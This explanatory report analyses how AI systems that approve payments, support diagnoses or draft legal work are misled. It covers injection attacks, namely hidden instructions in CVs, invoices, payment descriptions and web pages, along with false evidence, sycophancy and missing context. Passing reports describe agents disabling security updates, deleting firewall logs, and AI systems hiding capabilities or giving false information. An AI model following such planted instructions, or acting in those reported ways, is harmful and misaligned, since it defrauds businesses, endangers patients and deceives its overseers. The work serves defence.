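# How AI systems that approve payments, support diagnoses or draft legal work are misled, and how to assure them

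## What it means for an AI decision-maker to be misled

An AI decision-maker is an AI system whose output settles or strongly shapes a business decision, whether or not a person signs it off. Finance departments use such systems to approve invoices, clinics use them to suggest diagnoses and renew prescriptions, and law firms use them to read and draft documents. These systems all work on material that other people wrote, and that material can lead them to make a serious mistake without anyone breaking into a computer.

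### Language models and agents

Most AI decision-makers now run on a large language model, which the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describes as a statistical model trained on vast amounts of language. Given the text so far, the model predicts a likely next token (a word or piece of a word), adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. It receives the operator's instructions and the invoice or referral letter they apply to as one run of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in 2025, explains that the model does not inherently distinguish instructions from data.

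A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools, such as a payment system or a patient record, and let it work through several steps towards a goal. The model writes a request to use a tool, ordinary software carries it out, and the result comes back to the model as more text. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), also lists memory as a core part of an agent. A false statement saved to memory in one session can return in another.

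### From document to consequence

When a supplier's invoice arrives by email, for example, software extracts its text and places it alongside the operator's instructions, perhaps with the purchase order and earlier correspondence. The model reads all this and produces an output, such as a summary, a recommendation to pay or a request to the payment system. A person or an ordinary program may then check the output, for instance by comparing the bank account on the invoice with the one on file. If the check passes, or if there is none, the payment goes out and the ledger records the debt as settled.

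*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) divides the path of information through an AI agent into four parts: the information the agent reads, the instructions, tools and memory it uses to decide, the actions it takes, and the shared environment it writes to. The paper's experiments concern share trading, but it argues from published work that the scheme extends to medicine and law, where an agent might handle a referral letter or a court brief. The scheme is useful mainly because it includes the shared environment, which is easy to forget. For example, an AI-written note enters a patient's record, where later clinicians and software read it. If the note contains an error, copying carries it from one visit to the next.

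Outsiders write much of the input to these systems. Suppliers write invoices, and patients and other hospitals send messages and images. Litigation is the most extreme case, because the opposing party produces documents that a firm's review system must read. The safeguards on the systems' outputs differ by sector. Wang and Saxena observe that transaction limits, authentication and fraud scoring apply to every payer, human or machine, while medicine and law rely mostly on a trained person, the pharmacist or the signing lawyer, who is a safeguard only if he or she actually checks the output.

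### How much the system may decide

Engineers have graded automation for decades. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. For today's agents, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while an agent that can only call a calculator may run without supervision.

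The calculator shows why autonomy alone is a poor guide to risk. IMDA therefore also considers action-space, its term for what an agent's tools and permissions let it do. In a business decision, both bear on what the system's output settles. Decision authority, meaning how far the system may act alone, has five levels.

| Level | What the system does | Payments | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
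| Inform | Supplies facts from which a person decides | Reads the amount and due date off an invoice | Summarises a patient's history | Summarises a contract |
| Draft | Prepares a text or entry for a person to edit and adopt | Fills in a payment form | Writes discharge instructions | Writes a first version of a brief |
| Recommend | Proposes a particular decision | Advises paying the invoice | Suggests a diagnosis | Advises rejecting a clause |
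| Approve | Settles the decision, which someone or something else carries out | Clears the invoice for the next payment run | Renews a prescription, which a pharmacist fills | Clears a contract for signature |
| Execute | Settles the decision and carries it out | Sends the money | Changes the medication list in the record | Files the document with the court |

In Feng and colleagues' scale, the "approver" is the human who gives permission, whereas a system with authority to approve gives permission without a human.

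Authority is specific to each action, so one product can hold several levels at once. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital discharge assistant that drafts instructions and prepares medication changes but needs a clinician's approval before it updates the medication list or places a referral. In one of IMDA's payment examples, the agent asks a person before making a payment. In a looser arrangement, it asks only above a set amount. Below that amount it has authority to execute, which gives anyone submitting a false invoice a reason to keep it under the threshold.

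### The definition

An AI decision-maker is misled when the content it receives leads it to a wrong decision even though its software and accounts work as designed.

A decision is "wrong" here if it differs from what the organisation would have decided under its own rules had it known the facts. Paying an invoice that contains a hidden instruction to pay is not an error if the company really does owe the money. The misleading content must also have caused the wrong decision, meaning that the same system would have decided the same case correctly without it. Finally, the login must be genuine, the permissions must be those the administrator set, and the code must be what the developer shipped.

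Under this definition, a system can be misled without anyone intending to mislead it. The content may contain an instruction from someone with no right to give one (prompt injection), or it may be untrue (false evidence), even if the person who supplied it believes it.

The everyday sense of "misled" fits AI decision-makers well. In OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*, a third party "misleads the model" by slipping instructions into the conversation, which the company likens to phishing. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds and will sometimes be lied to by customers. A deceived worker uses real authority on false grounds, and a sensible employer expects this occasionally and caps the refunds. The outcomes are more alike than the mechanisms, because a clerk knows that a sentence printed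 on an invoice is not an order from the boss, while a language model has no built-in boundary between the content it reads and the instructions it should follow.

### Failures that look similar

An AI agent is misled when it accepts false information, such as a false invoice, and acts on it with its own authority. In an intrusion, by contrast, someone steals access or alters software. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, includes an intrusion scenario about a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. Because every action runs under a trusted identity, the audit logs look legitimate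 and the fraud goes unnoticed for longer. When an agent is misled, the logs correctly record that the authorised agent approved the payment. New passwords and a clean reinstallation would repair the damage in the procurement scenario, but would not stop a misled agent from accepting the next false invoice.

Attackers can also tamper with a system before it goes into use. Goh and colleagues describe attackers who plant false material in training data or edit a model's internal parameters, and they warn that hospitals may later mistake the results for attacks on the running system. Screening patients' letters as they arrive will not find the fault, and whoever supplied the model is responsible for fixing it.

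A hallucination is something a model invents without being led to it by the input. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners attribute hallucinations to training, which typically rewards output resembling text that people rate highly and does not teach a model to detect the limits of its knowledge. A model asked for a legal precedent may produce a plausible case that no court decided. The error cannot be traced to a false document because it originated in the model.

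A model may also depart from its operator's wishes when its input is honest. The same guidance gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which switches off security updates because they require reboots. It also reports that some AI systems have given false information or hidden their capabilities. In these cases the fault lies in the objective, or in what the model learned of it in training. An outside observer can find it hard to tell such a model from one that has been misled. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a malicious insider with no authority over IT asks a software-update agent to install a patch and, in passing, to delete the firewall logs, and the agent does both. An investigator who saw only the missing logs might suspect that the agent was hiding its own actions, when it had followed an instruction it should not have accepted.

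Rerunning the case with clean material helps to separate these failures. If the error disappears, the original material probably caused it. But one rerun proves little, since agents can act differently on identical prompts, as the agencies point out.

### Two borderline cases

An AI system can be misled by a citation that another model invented, if an author publishes the citation and the system later retrieves it and relies on it. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined 17,842 papers from six computational linguistics conferences. They matched references against databases of real papers, then checked the doubtful ones by hand. They found 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025 with at least one reference to a work they could not find. They treat these counts as a lower bound. They also caution against blaming every author for using AI carelessly, because some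 may have copied an already false entry from Google Scholar or a reference manager.

The definition covers this case if one applies it to each decision separately. The first system hallucinated, and the second was misled, since it received a false reference from outside and its software worked as intended. Wang and Saxena reach the same view about invented precedents that pass from one legal filing to the next. They describe the agents that copy these precedents as "not compromised" and as behaving correctly given what they read. Calling the behaviour correct is too generous to the designers, who could have made the second system look up the case, but Wang and Saxena are right that the weakness lies in what the system accepts as a source. The same reasoning applies to a single agent that saves its own invention to memory and reads it back a week later as fact.

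Tampered software that alters a user's message on its way to the model is harder to classify. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated malicious code in a patient's web browser that added hidden instructions to the patient's first question. The patient in the scenario was pregnant, and the attack was meant to make the model recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended it in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four of five. None of them recommended it without the added instructions.

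This case should be labelled an intrusion that delivers misleading content, because somebody altered software that the service depends on, and so the condition that everything works as designed fails. The model still received some text and gave a wrong answer, as with ordinary misleading content, but the people responsible have to repair the browser as well as protect the decision. We can still learn a good deal about misled systems from the experiment, because the same words could reach the model inside a document that nobody tampered with. The experiment measures how the models respond to the text, not how easily an attacker could put it there. Even the measure of their response is rough, because it comes from five runs per model on one scenario, with models from 2025.

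### When an error becomes business-critical

Most wrong decisions are a nuisance. Whether an error becomes critical to a business depends on how large the loss is, how hard it is to reverse and how long the error goes undiscovered.

The loss can be harm to a patient as well as money. In Lee and colleagues' study, five clinicians graded the harm in the test scenarios by clinical consequences, reversibility and regulators' warnings against the treatment. They rated recommending red ginseng for diabetes, which might delay proper care, as moderate harm and recommending thalidomide in pregnancy as extremely high harm.

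IMDA illustrates reversibility by contrasting an agent that schedules meetings, which it can reschedule, with one that emails people outside the organisation. Contracts and sales are even harder to reverse, because other obligations come to depend on them. Wang and Saxena rate the irreversibility of agents' actions as high in healthcare, since nobody can take back a drug that a patient has swallowed, and as medium in payments and law. Many bank transfers cannot be recalled, although card payments have chargebacks. A lawyer can correct a filing, but missing a deadline may end the claim.

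Time to discovery multiplies everything else, because a system that errs once on a certain kind of document will probably err on the next one too. Before anyone notices, the loss comes to roughly

*decisions per day × share that go wrong × loss per wrong decision × days until discovery,*

less whatever the business can recover. Imagine a company whose system approves 200 invoices a day and misdirects one in a hundred, at $5,000 each. It loses $10,000 a day. If an accountant spots the pattern after ten working days, the bill is $100,000; after sixty, it is $600,000, and by then the chance of recalling the early payments has probably gone.

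Medicine also does badly on this measure. Wang and Saxena rate harm there as highly stealthy because a clinical error can resemble the ordinary course of a disease. They give law a medium rating because a fabricated citation is discovered once somebody looks it up, and payments a medium rating because fraud monitoring flags many abnormal transactions. These are the researchers' own judgements, and the one for payments looks optimistic where a system has been misled. A payment that went through the normal approval route, to a plausible supplier and for a plausible amount, may not look abnormal.

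Some companies already sort work this way. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation firm, scored each type of internal IT request by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles password resets and similar requests, about 60 per cent of the total, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample of them biweekly. An engineer must approve the 30 per cent that are only partly reversible before the agent acts. Auditing a sample is reasonable for password resets, because a missed error does little harm and someone can correct it later, but it would be a poor safeguard for bank transfers. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are more cautious and advise organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out most payments, prescriptions and court filings.

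## How content steers the decision without a break-in

What an AI system reads can lead it to a wrong decision in four ways. The material may contain a hidden instruction, it may be untrue, it may include a mistaken opinion that the system's user presses on it, or it may lack information that would have changed the decision. A defence against one of these often doesn't protect against another. For example, software that finds hidden instructions in invoices will pass a false invoice that contains none.

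### Instructions hidden in the material

In some prompt injections, the user types the unauthorised instruction. Goh and colleagues imagine a user who tells a poorly secured hospital system to disregard its rules and list every patient with a certain diagnosis. In indirect prompt injection, someone places the instruction in material the system reads while working, such as an invoice, a web page or a court filing. Indirect injection is the greater concern for business decisions because outsiders can use it without logging in.

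David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate adds an instruction to their CV, hidden from human readers, to approve them for interview. Software extracts all the text from the file and combines it with the recruiter's instructions, so the model receives both sets of instructions in one passage. The model may follow the candidate's instruction because developers train models to carry out instructions, and this one is clear and relevant to the task. If it does, the recruiter sees a recommendation to interview that looks like any other.

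A person reading the printed CV would also miss the hidden sentence, but it would not affect them. Someone who did see it would notice that it addresses the reader instead of describing the candidate's experience, and would know that candidates are not allowed to score themselves. Most employers would treat it as a reason to reject the application.

Instructions can also come in other formats. Goh and colleagues warn about clinical notes that a hospital imports from elsewhere, and cite an experiment by Clusmann and colleagues in which instructions embedded in text and images made models significantly less accurate at detecting malignant lesions. *AI Agent Traps*, a Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, cites a study of 280 web pages whose code contained instructions that visitors could not see. The instructions altered between 15 and 29 per cent of the summaries, depending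 on the model.

### False evidence

False evidence, such as an invented treatment guideline or a letter falsely announcing that a supplier has changed banks, can steer a model's decision without containing any instruction. The document is well formed and on the right subject, and usually nothing in the file contradicts it. The model gives it weight because the operator asked for an answer based on the documents supplied. A careful accounts clerk might notice that the new account is in a different country from the supplier, or that the letter arrived two days before a large payment. The clerk could also ring the supplier on the number already on file.

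The largest experiment on false evidence in medicine is by Omar, Sorin and colleagues, who published *Mapping the susceptibility of large language models to medical misinformation* in The Lancet Digital Health in 2026. They put more than 3.4 million queries to 20 models, including GPT-4o, versions of Llama and Gemma, and several models trained specially for medicine. (Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the announcement from the lead researchers' institution, counts nine leading models and over a million prompts, but Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) also gives the number of models as 20.)

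The false claims in *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* came from three collections. For the first, two physicians took real hospital discharge notes and inserted one fabricated recommendation into each. For the second, physicians picked 140 examples of misinformation from more than 760 posts on two public forums. The third contained simulated clinical scenarios, 300 by Mount Sinai's count, which physicians had checked for realism. The researchers asked each model whether the text contained medically incorrect or fabricated information, first in neutral wording and then in ten versions that each added a fallacious argument, such as an appeal to authority.

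Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that, with neutral wording, the models accepted 46.1 per cent of the false recommendations in discharge notes and 8.9 per cent of the false claims in forum posts. One altered note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted the advice. A gastroenterologist would probably have questioned it. Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concluded that the way a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct.

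The comparison between 46 and 9 per cent does not quite establish that, because the two collections held different claims. Science-Based Medicine describes the forum posts as the same false claims in casual language, but the posts contained rumours already in circulation, such as the supposed benefits of rectal garlic. A model's training data probably included rebuttals of these rumours, but is less likely to have included rebuttals of advice that a physician invented for the experiment. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how familiar the falsehoods were.

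The ten added arguments give a cleaner test of wording, because the claim stays the same while the framing changes. Across all three collections, the models accepted 32 per cent of claims in neutral wording. Acceptance rose only slightly, to 35 per cent, when the prompt falsely added that a senior clinician endorsed the claim, and to 34 per cent when it warned of dire consequences for ignoring the claim. An appeal to popularity cut acceptance to roughly one in eight, perhaps because models have learned to associate "everyone says so" with bad reasoning.

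The 46 per cent figure is still more relevant to a hospital, because its systems read discharge notes. The experiment may understate the problem, because the researchers asked the models to look for errors, which a clinician who wants a summary normally does not do. But they also forced the models to answer yes or no, whereas a model in ordinary use could express doubt.

Models differed widely in how often they accepted the false claims. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, accepted 10.6 per cent overall, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B-it accepted up to 64 per cent. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) averaged above 45 per cent, and those with more than 30 billion typically stayed below 25 per cent. Several medically trained models did worse than general ones. One medical model, MediPhi, accepted none of the claims, but only because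 it refused to answer almost every question.

False claims of permission, such as a message saying that the finance director has already approved a transfer, are a kind of false evidence that matters for payments. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card that Anthropic published for those models in September 2026, describes Mythos 5.1's acceptance of authorisations it cannot verify as a relative weakness. (A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model.) The commentary also notes that resistance to indirect prompt injection had improved.

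### A user's own mistaken opinion

The misleading content can also come from the person the system is supposed to serve, when their question suggests an answer. For example, a doctor describes a patient and adds that it looks like pneumonia, or a manager asks whether a contract is safe to sign and mentions that the liability clause is standard.

That answer deserves some weight, because the doctor has examined the patient and the model has not. But developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like being agreed with, so models learn to go along with the user, a habit known as sycophancy. *When Helpfulness Backfires* (2025) tested it with requests for illogical medical content, based on a list of 550 common drugs that pairs each brand name with its generic name. The models did not reliably refuse, even when they had the knowledge to recognise that the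 request was factually wrong. A high score on a medical examination is therefore weak evidence that a model will correct a mistaken doctor.

Pressure can build over a conversation. Goh and colleagues report a study in which Agarwal and colleagues exploited sycophancy over several turns to make ten models reveal their hidden operating instructions. The average success rate rose from 17.7 to 86.2 per cent. Extracting hidden instructions is different from changing a diagnosis, and some of the models, such as GPT-4, are now old. But the result does show that a model that first refuses a request may still comply if the user can keep talking.

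The most damaging form in a business setting is content steering, in which the model adopts a user's diagnosis or proposal and presents it as its own independent analysis. Researchers have tested this with clinicians' own diagnoses. The user reads the reply as a second opinion and becomes more confident, although the reply adds no evidence. A careful colleague would ask what else could explain the symptoms, and would notice when someone repeated a claim more firmly without a new reason. Junior staff also defer to senior staff, which is why some hospitals and law firms ask the second reader to form a view before hearing the first reader's.

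### Missing or outdated context

A file can mislead even when every statement in it is true. Suppose a company asks an AI system whether a supplier's liability is capped. The system receives the original contract, which sets a cap of $1 million, but not the amendment that removed the cap. It quotes the clause correctly but wrongly answers that the cap applies.

A model that is given a clause without its amendment will still give weight to the clause. The amendment can influence the answer only if something else in the input points to it, such as a cross-reference or a gap in the numbering. In many products, a search program first selects the passages that seem relevant, and the model does not receive anything the search leaves out. Old information can also mislead the model, because last year's allergy list reads just like this year's unless it carries a date and the model takes the date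 into account.

Information can also be in a model's input and have little effect on its output. Franklin and colleagues describe research showing that models use material at the beginning or end of a long input better than material in the middle. If a key fact is in the middle of a 400-page file, the model may therefore make the same error as if the fact were missing.

An experienced contracts manager might avoid the mistake because they remember negotiating the amendment, notice that the contract refers to later changes, or think it odd that a supplier of this size still has a 2019 agreement. Much of this knowledge comes from working in the organisation and isn't recorded in any document. The error is also hard to find afterwards, because a reviewer who checks the answer against the file will find that they match. Someone with an interest in the outcome can also cause the error deliberately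 by submitting only the favourable records.

### The "AI Agent Traps" classification

Franklin and colleagues offer a broader classification of "agent traps", which are web pages or other digital content designed to misdirect an AI agent. They sort the traps by the part of the agent's work each targets. Content injection traps hide commands where software reads them but people do not. Semantic manipulation traps bias the agent's reasoning through slanted or authoritative wording, without giving an order. Cognitive state traps plant false material in the agent's memory or in the collections it searches. Behavioural control traps are explicit commands to take a harmful action, such as sending out private data. Systemic traps aim to make many agents fail together, for instance by sending them all after the same scarce resource. Human-in-the-loop traps use the agent to mislead the person supervising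 it. Franklin and colleagues describe these last two categories as more theoretical, and content injection and behavioural control as better understood. The scheme covers only content engineered to do harm, so it leaves out honest mistakes and missing documents, such as a doctor's wrong diagnosis or an amendment that nobody uploaded.

### Why the weakness is structural

Security specialists often compare prompt injection with an older problem called SQL injection. SQL is a language that software uses to send commands to a database. Suppose a website has a surname field and pastes whatever a visitor types there into a command that looks up the customer. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a surname can change the command, which may then expose or alter every record in the database.

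Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with an empty slot for the surname and supplies the surname separately. The database treats whatever goes into the slot as a value and never runs it as a command.

David C argues that the comparison is dangerous because the same fix does not work for language models. A language model has no such slot, because it reads the instructions and the invoice as one run of text. A developer can put tags around the invoice to mark it as data, and David C reports that Microsoft found this makes injection harder. But the tags are also text, which the model takes into account along with everything else, and it will sometimes continue as if they were absent.

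The same limitation applies to provenance, meaning who wrote a piece of input and who could have changed it. A company's mail server records where a message came from, and its accounting software records which employee edited a supplier's details. Much of this information is lost when software turns the material into text for the model. The only remaining evidence may be a line saying the message is from the finance director, which anyone could have typed. Even if the developer adds an accurate label, no fixed rule in the model makes it follow the label.

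Training adds to the difficulty, because models are trained to be helpful and a helpful answer usually follows the context. Users sometimes want an assistant to act on instructions in a document, as when they forward a colleague's email and ask it to do what the colleague asks. An invoice is also a request, for money. Whether the system should comply depends on who is asking and what that person is entitled to ask for, and the system can't establish either from the wording of the request. Training a model to ignore every instruction in every document would make it safer but much less useful.

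For these reasons David C prefers to describe a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without those privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C expects that with a language model they can only make the confusion rarer and limit the damage.

This argument applies to models as developers build them today. A future design might separate instructions from data properly, but that would deal only with hidden instructions. A database with perfect parameterised queries will still store a false surname, and a model that never followed instructions in an invoice could still treat false bank details printed on it as correct.

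### How well current models resist hidden instructions

Published tests mostly measure an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which a hidden instruction makes the model do what the attacker wanted. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. In the 41 scenarios, agents used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer. Attacks succeeded against every model, 8,648 times in total, or in about 3.2 per cent of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 17-fold difference.

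Newer models have done better on some tests. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by organising attacks on them, runs a recurring public competition with the British and American governments' AI institutes and several developers. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds from late 2025 to August 2026 and describes scenarios in which attackers try to cause irreversible harm, including unintended financial transactions. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model had the best result so far on an external Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it includes. However, when working as an agent without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in production, Opus 5.5 refused openly malicious requests less often than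 any other model in the card's comparison.

In OpenAI's tests, indirect attacks succeeded far more often than direct ones. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, the company updated its results on 3 August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 per cent (one in 2,000) of direct attacks from GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to find them. In the indirect tests, where the instruction arrived in an email, web page, file or tool response, attacks succeeded 3.77 per cent of the time against Sol, 3.32 per cent against its sister model Terra and 2.94 per cent against another, Luna.

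The attackers and the tasks were different in these tests, and perhaps the definition of success was too, so the numbers do not show that GPT-5.6 Sol is seven times as easy to mislead as Claude Opus 4.5. The definition of success can greatly change the measured rate. Franklin and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark in which simple injections partly diverted agents in up to 86 per cent of scenarios, although the agents completed the attacker's whole task far less often. There is no single industry-wide rate, but a buyer can compare two models on the same test, or follow one developer's models over time on an unchanged test.

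The percentages also do not measure the chance that a particular company will suffer a loss. TechRepublic points out that OpenAI's figures describe attempts in its own test environments and do not estimate breaches in real use. Real use might be safer, since a payment system may have a transaction limit or a second approval that the test left out. It might also be more dangerous, because an average over many scenarios can hide one in which attacks usually work, and a criminal needs only one such scenario. The competition also uncovered general strategies that worked on 21 of the 41 target behaviours and on models from several families. A method that succeeds against one company's invoice system may therefore succeed against others, and an attacker who fails can usually try again.

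The number of attacks also matters. Suppose a company receives 50 invoices a year that contain hidden instructions, and 3 per cent of these attacks succeed, an average of 1.5 a year. If an external limit caps each loss at $5,000, the expected annual cost is $7,500, which many companies would accept. If the system can send $500,000 without anyone's approval, the expected annual cost is $750,000.

### Will better models and filters make this a minor risk?

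These results could reasonably suggest that the problem is disappearing. A success rate of one in 2,000 for direct attacks is already lower than the error rate of many human processes. Developers now train models against automated attackers that produce new attacks faster than people can, and filters can remove suspicious text before a model reads it. The history of SQL injection is also somewhat encouraging. By David C's account, attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites because developers adopted better tools and defaults. Businesses also continue to use email despite persistent fraud.

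Much of this is right for hidden instructions. Success rates have fallen and will probably fall further. But indirect attacks, which reach a system through documents such as invoices and referral letters, still succeeded about once in 27 attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters are weaker than they sound, because attackers can rephrase an instruction in endless ways and a filter that blocks known phrases will miss the others. David C advises buyers to be wary of any product that claims to stop prompt injection altogether. SQL injection became rare after developers adopted a method that removes its cause, but no equivalent exists for language models.

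The optimistic view is also partly right about false evidence. The larger models in the experiment by Omar and colleagues generally accepted fewer false medical claims, and today's best models have far more medical knowledge than GPT-4o did. Knowledge of how to treat a bleeding oesophagus can help a model recognise bad advice about cold milk, if the model applies that knowledge.

General knowledge does not supply facts about a particular business or patient. A model cannot work out from its medical training whether a patient stopped taking warfarin last week. If it reads a convincing letter giving a supplier's new bank details, it cannot determine from the letter alone whether the account belongs to the supplier, however capable the model is. An instruction filter will not flag the letter, because the letter contains no improper instruction. A person or other software has to check the account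 with a source that the letter's sender does not control.

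## AI that approves and sends payments

Accounts payable, the department that pays a company's suppliers, is an obvious place to use an AI decision-maker because the work is repetitive and mostly arrives as text. Fraudsters have been sending false invoices to these departments for decades, and an AI system that takes over a clerk's work will receive them too.

### From invoice to payment

Suppose a company has bought 40 laptops for $40,000 and the supplier emails an invoice. Anyone who knows the company's email address can send a similar invoice, copy the supplier's logo and paste in a made-up conversation in which the chief executive approves the purchase. Software then extracts the payee, amount, due date and bank account that the invoice's writer chose.

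The system then looks up the supplier in the company's records, which usually hold the bank account to pay. If it always pays the account on file, a false account number on an invoice won't redirect the payment. A fraudster therefore has to get the record changed, perhaps by writing to the company to say the supplier has changed banks, or by using a web portal where suppliers edit their details. An agent that can both read email and edit supplier records could make the change itself in response to a fraudulent message.

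Next, the system compares the invoice with the purchase order and the record of what arrived. Employees write these records, so an outsider has less influence over them. That protection is weaker if the system is allowed to correct a purchase order to fit an invoice, because it could then alter the record that should have exposed a false invoice.

| Step | Who can write what the system reads | Wrong decision that could follow |
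|---|---|---|
| Receiving the email | Anyone with the company's address | Accepting an impostor as the supplier, or rushing to meet a false deadline |
| Reading the invoice | The supplier or an impostor | Recording an inflated amount or the wrong bank account |
| Looking up the supplier | Finance staff, suppliers who use the portal, and anyone who deceives them | Saving changed bank details, or picking the wrong one of two similar payees |
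| Comparing with order and delivery | Buyers, warehouse staff and sometimes the agent | Paying twice, or paying for goods that never came |
| Approving | Colleagues, and outsiders who imitate them | Relying on permission that nobody gave |
| Sending the money | Finance staff, who set the limits and payment dates | Paying the fraudster, if an earlier error has survived |
| Reading past transactions | Anyone who has sent the company money | Repeating a payment, or passing on a false message |

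Some of these errors happen without fraud. A supplier who hasn't heard back may send the invoice again with a new date and a slightly different reference, and a system that compares only the references will pay twice.

### Demonstrations

Even the description line on a bank transfer can mislead an AI system. In April 2026, Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, reported a weakness in the assistant that the digital bank bunq offers in its app. They wrote for Blue41, a company that sells monitoring for AI agents. (A later version of the account does not name the bank.)

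The researchers transferred €0.02 to a customer's account and wrote instructions for the assistant in the payment description. When the customer asked a routine question about recent transactions, the app retrieved the description and passed it to the model with the rest of the data. The assistant then displayed a fake request to log in again that appeared to come from the bank. Such a message can mention the customer's real transactions, which the sender of an ordinary phishing email would not know.

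The attack relied on customers trusting what the assistant told them. It did not need permission to move money, because a customer who believed the request could hand over their login details. The bank already had filters against prompt injection, but they did not stop this text, which looked much like an ordinary transaction description when read alone. Blue41 and the bank discussed giving the assistant fewer of these descriptions, restricting the links it could show and monitoring it for unusual answers. Blue41 reports that the two companies tested the resulting changes together and that the changes fixed the weakness. Its account describes a controlled demonstration, not an attack on a real customer, and includes no statement from bunq.

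Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has described two ways to defraud retailers through shopping agents. In one, a website offering discounts leads the agent to add a gift card for the fraudster to a customer's basket. In the other, an agent obtains a refund for goods that nobody returned. Unit 42 invented these scenarios with help from language models, so they are weaker evidence than the bunq test, in which a working product failed. Still, the weakness in the gift-card scenario is plausible, because a customer who sees only the total price before approving a basket may not notice an extra item.

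### Attempts seen in the wild

On 22 October 2026, the email security company Sublime Security observed invoice-fraud emails that also addressed AI readers. Its *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* lists a report about them dated 26 October. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes invoices of about $88,000 that appeared to come from a North American cybersecurity company. The senders posed as the target's chief executive or co-founder, added false earlier replies and offered a 10 per cent discount that was about to expire. Most recipients were financial controllers, who manage a company's accounts.

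The emails also contained text, invisible to people, that told any AI agent reading the mailbox to forward the email and its invoice, unchanged, to an address at the same company. This could help the fraud succeed without the agent paying anything, because it would hide the best clue, which is that the invoice came from a stranger. An accounts clerk who receives an invoice from the controller's mailbox may assume that the controller has checked it, and software that processes incoming invoices may accept it as an internal message.

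Sublime tried the emails on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, others included it in their summaries, and some recognised the trick and advised reporting the message. Trent does not report that any agent forwarded an invoice or that any company paid.

In June, Scholten and Filar (2026) wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the hidden instructions Sublime had found earlier in the year were instead meant to make AI security tools classify a harmful email as safe. This matters for payments too, because a filter misled in this way can let a false invoice through. It is less clear how often this works. An interviewee told IT Brew of "a few dozen" emails with hidden text in one week, but also said, "We did not see it work."

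*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found on the web. The first targeted agents that write software. The attackers set up a site that looked like documentation for a programming library and filled it with search terms so that an agent looking for help would find it. Hidden text presented a $3 licence as the way to fix an error. The site also offered payment in cryptocurrency and showed a worthless access key to anyone who paid. Human visitors saw the same payment options, so the fraud could also work on them. Zscaler linked ten software repositories to similar sites.

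To test the method, Zscaler built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, then ran it with 26 language models in an environment with no real money. Four models paid: two versions of Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler had deliberately set no spending limit and told the agent to operate independently, so the test shows what a model might do when nothing else restrains it. Businesses do not use the 26 models equally, so the 15 per cent of models that paid is not an estimate of the share of agents in use that would pay.

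In the second campaign, the attackers imitated DeBank, a service that tracks cryptocurrency holdings, and added hidden text to make AI systems recommend the false site. Zscaler again tested 26 models. No model trusted the false site when Zscaler also provided the official one. Without the official site, GPT-5.4 accepted the false one when it appeared among other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only source. The same models did better with the official site because they could compare the false address with a genuine one. Companies keep suppliers' bank details on file so that they can make the same kind of comparison.

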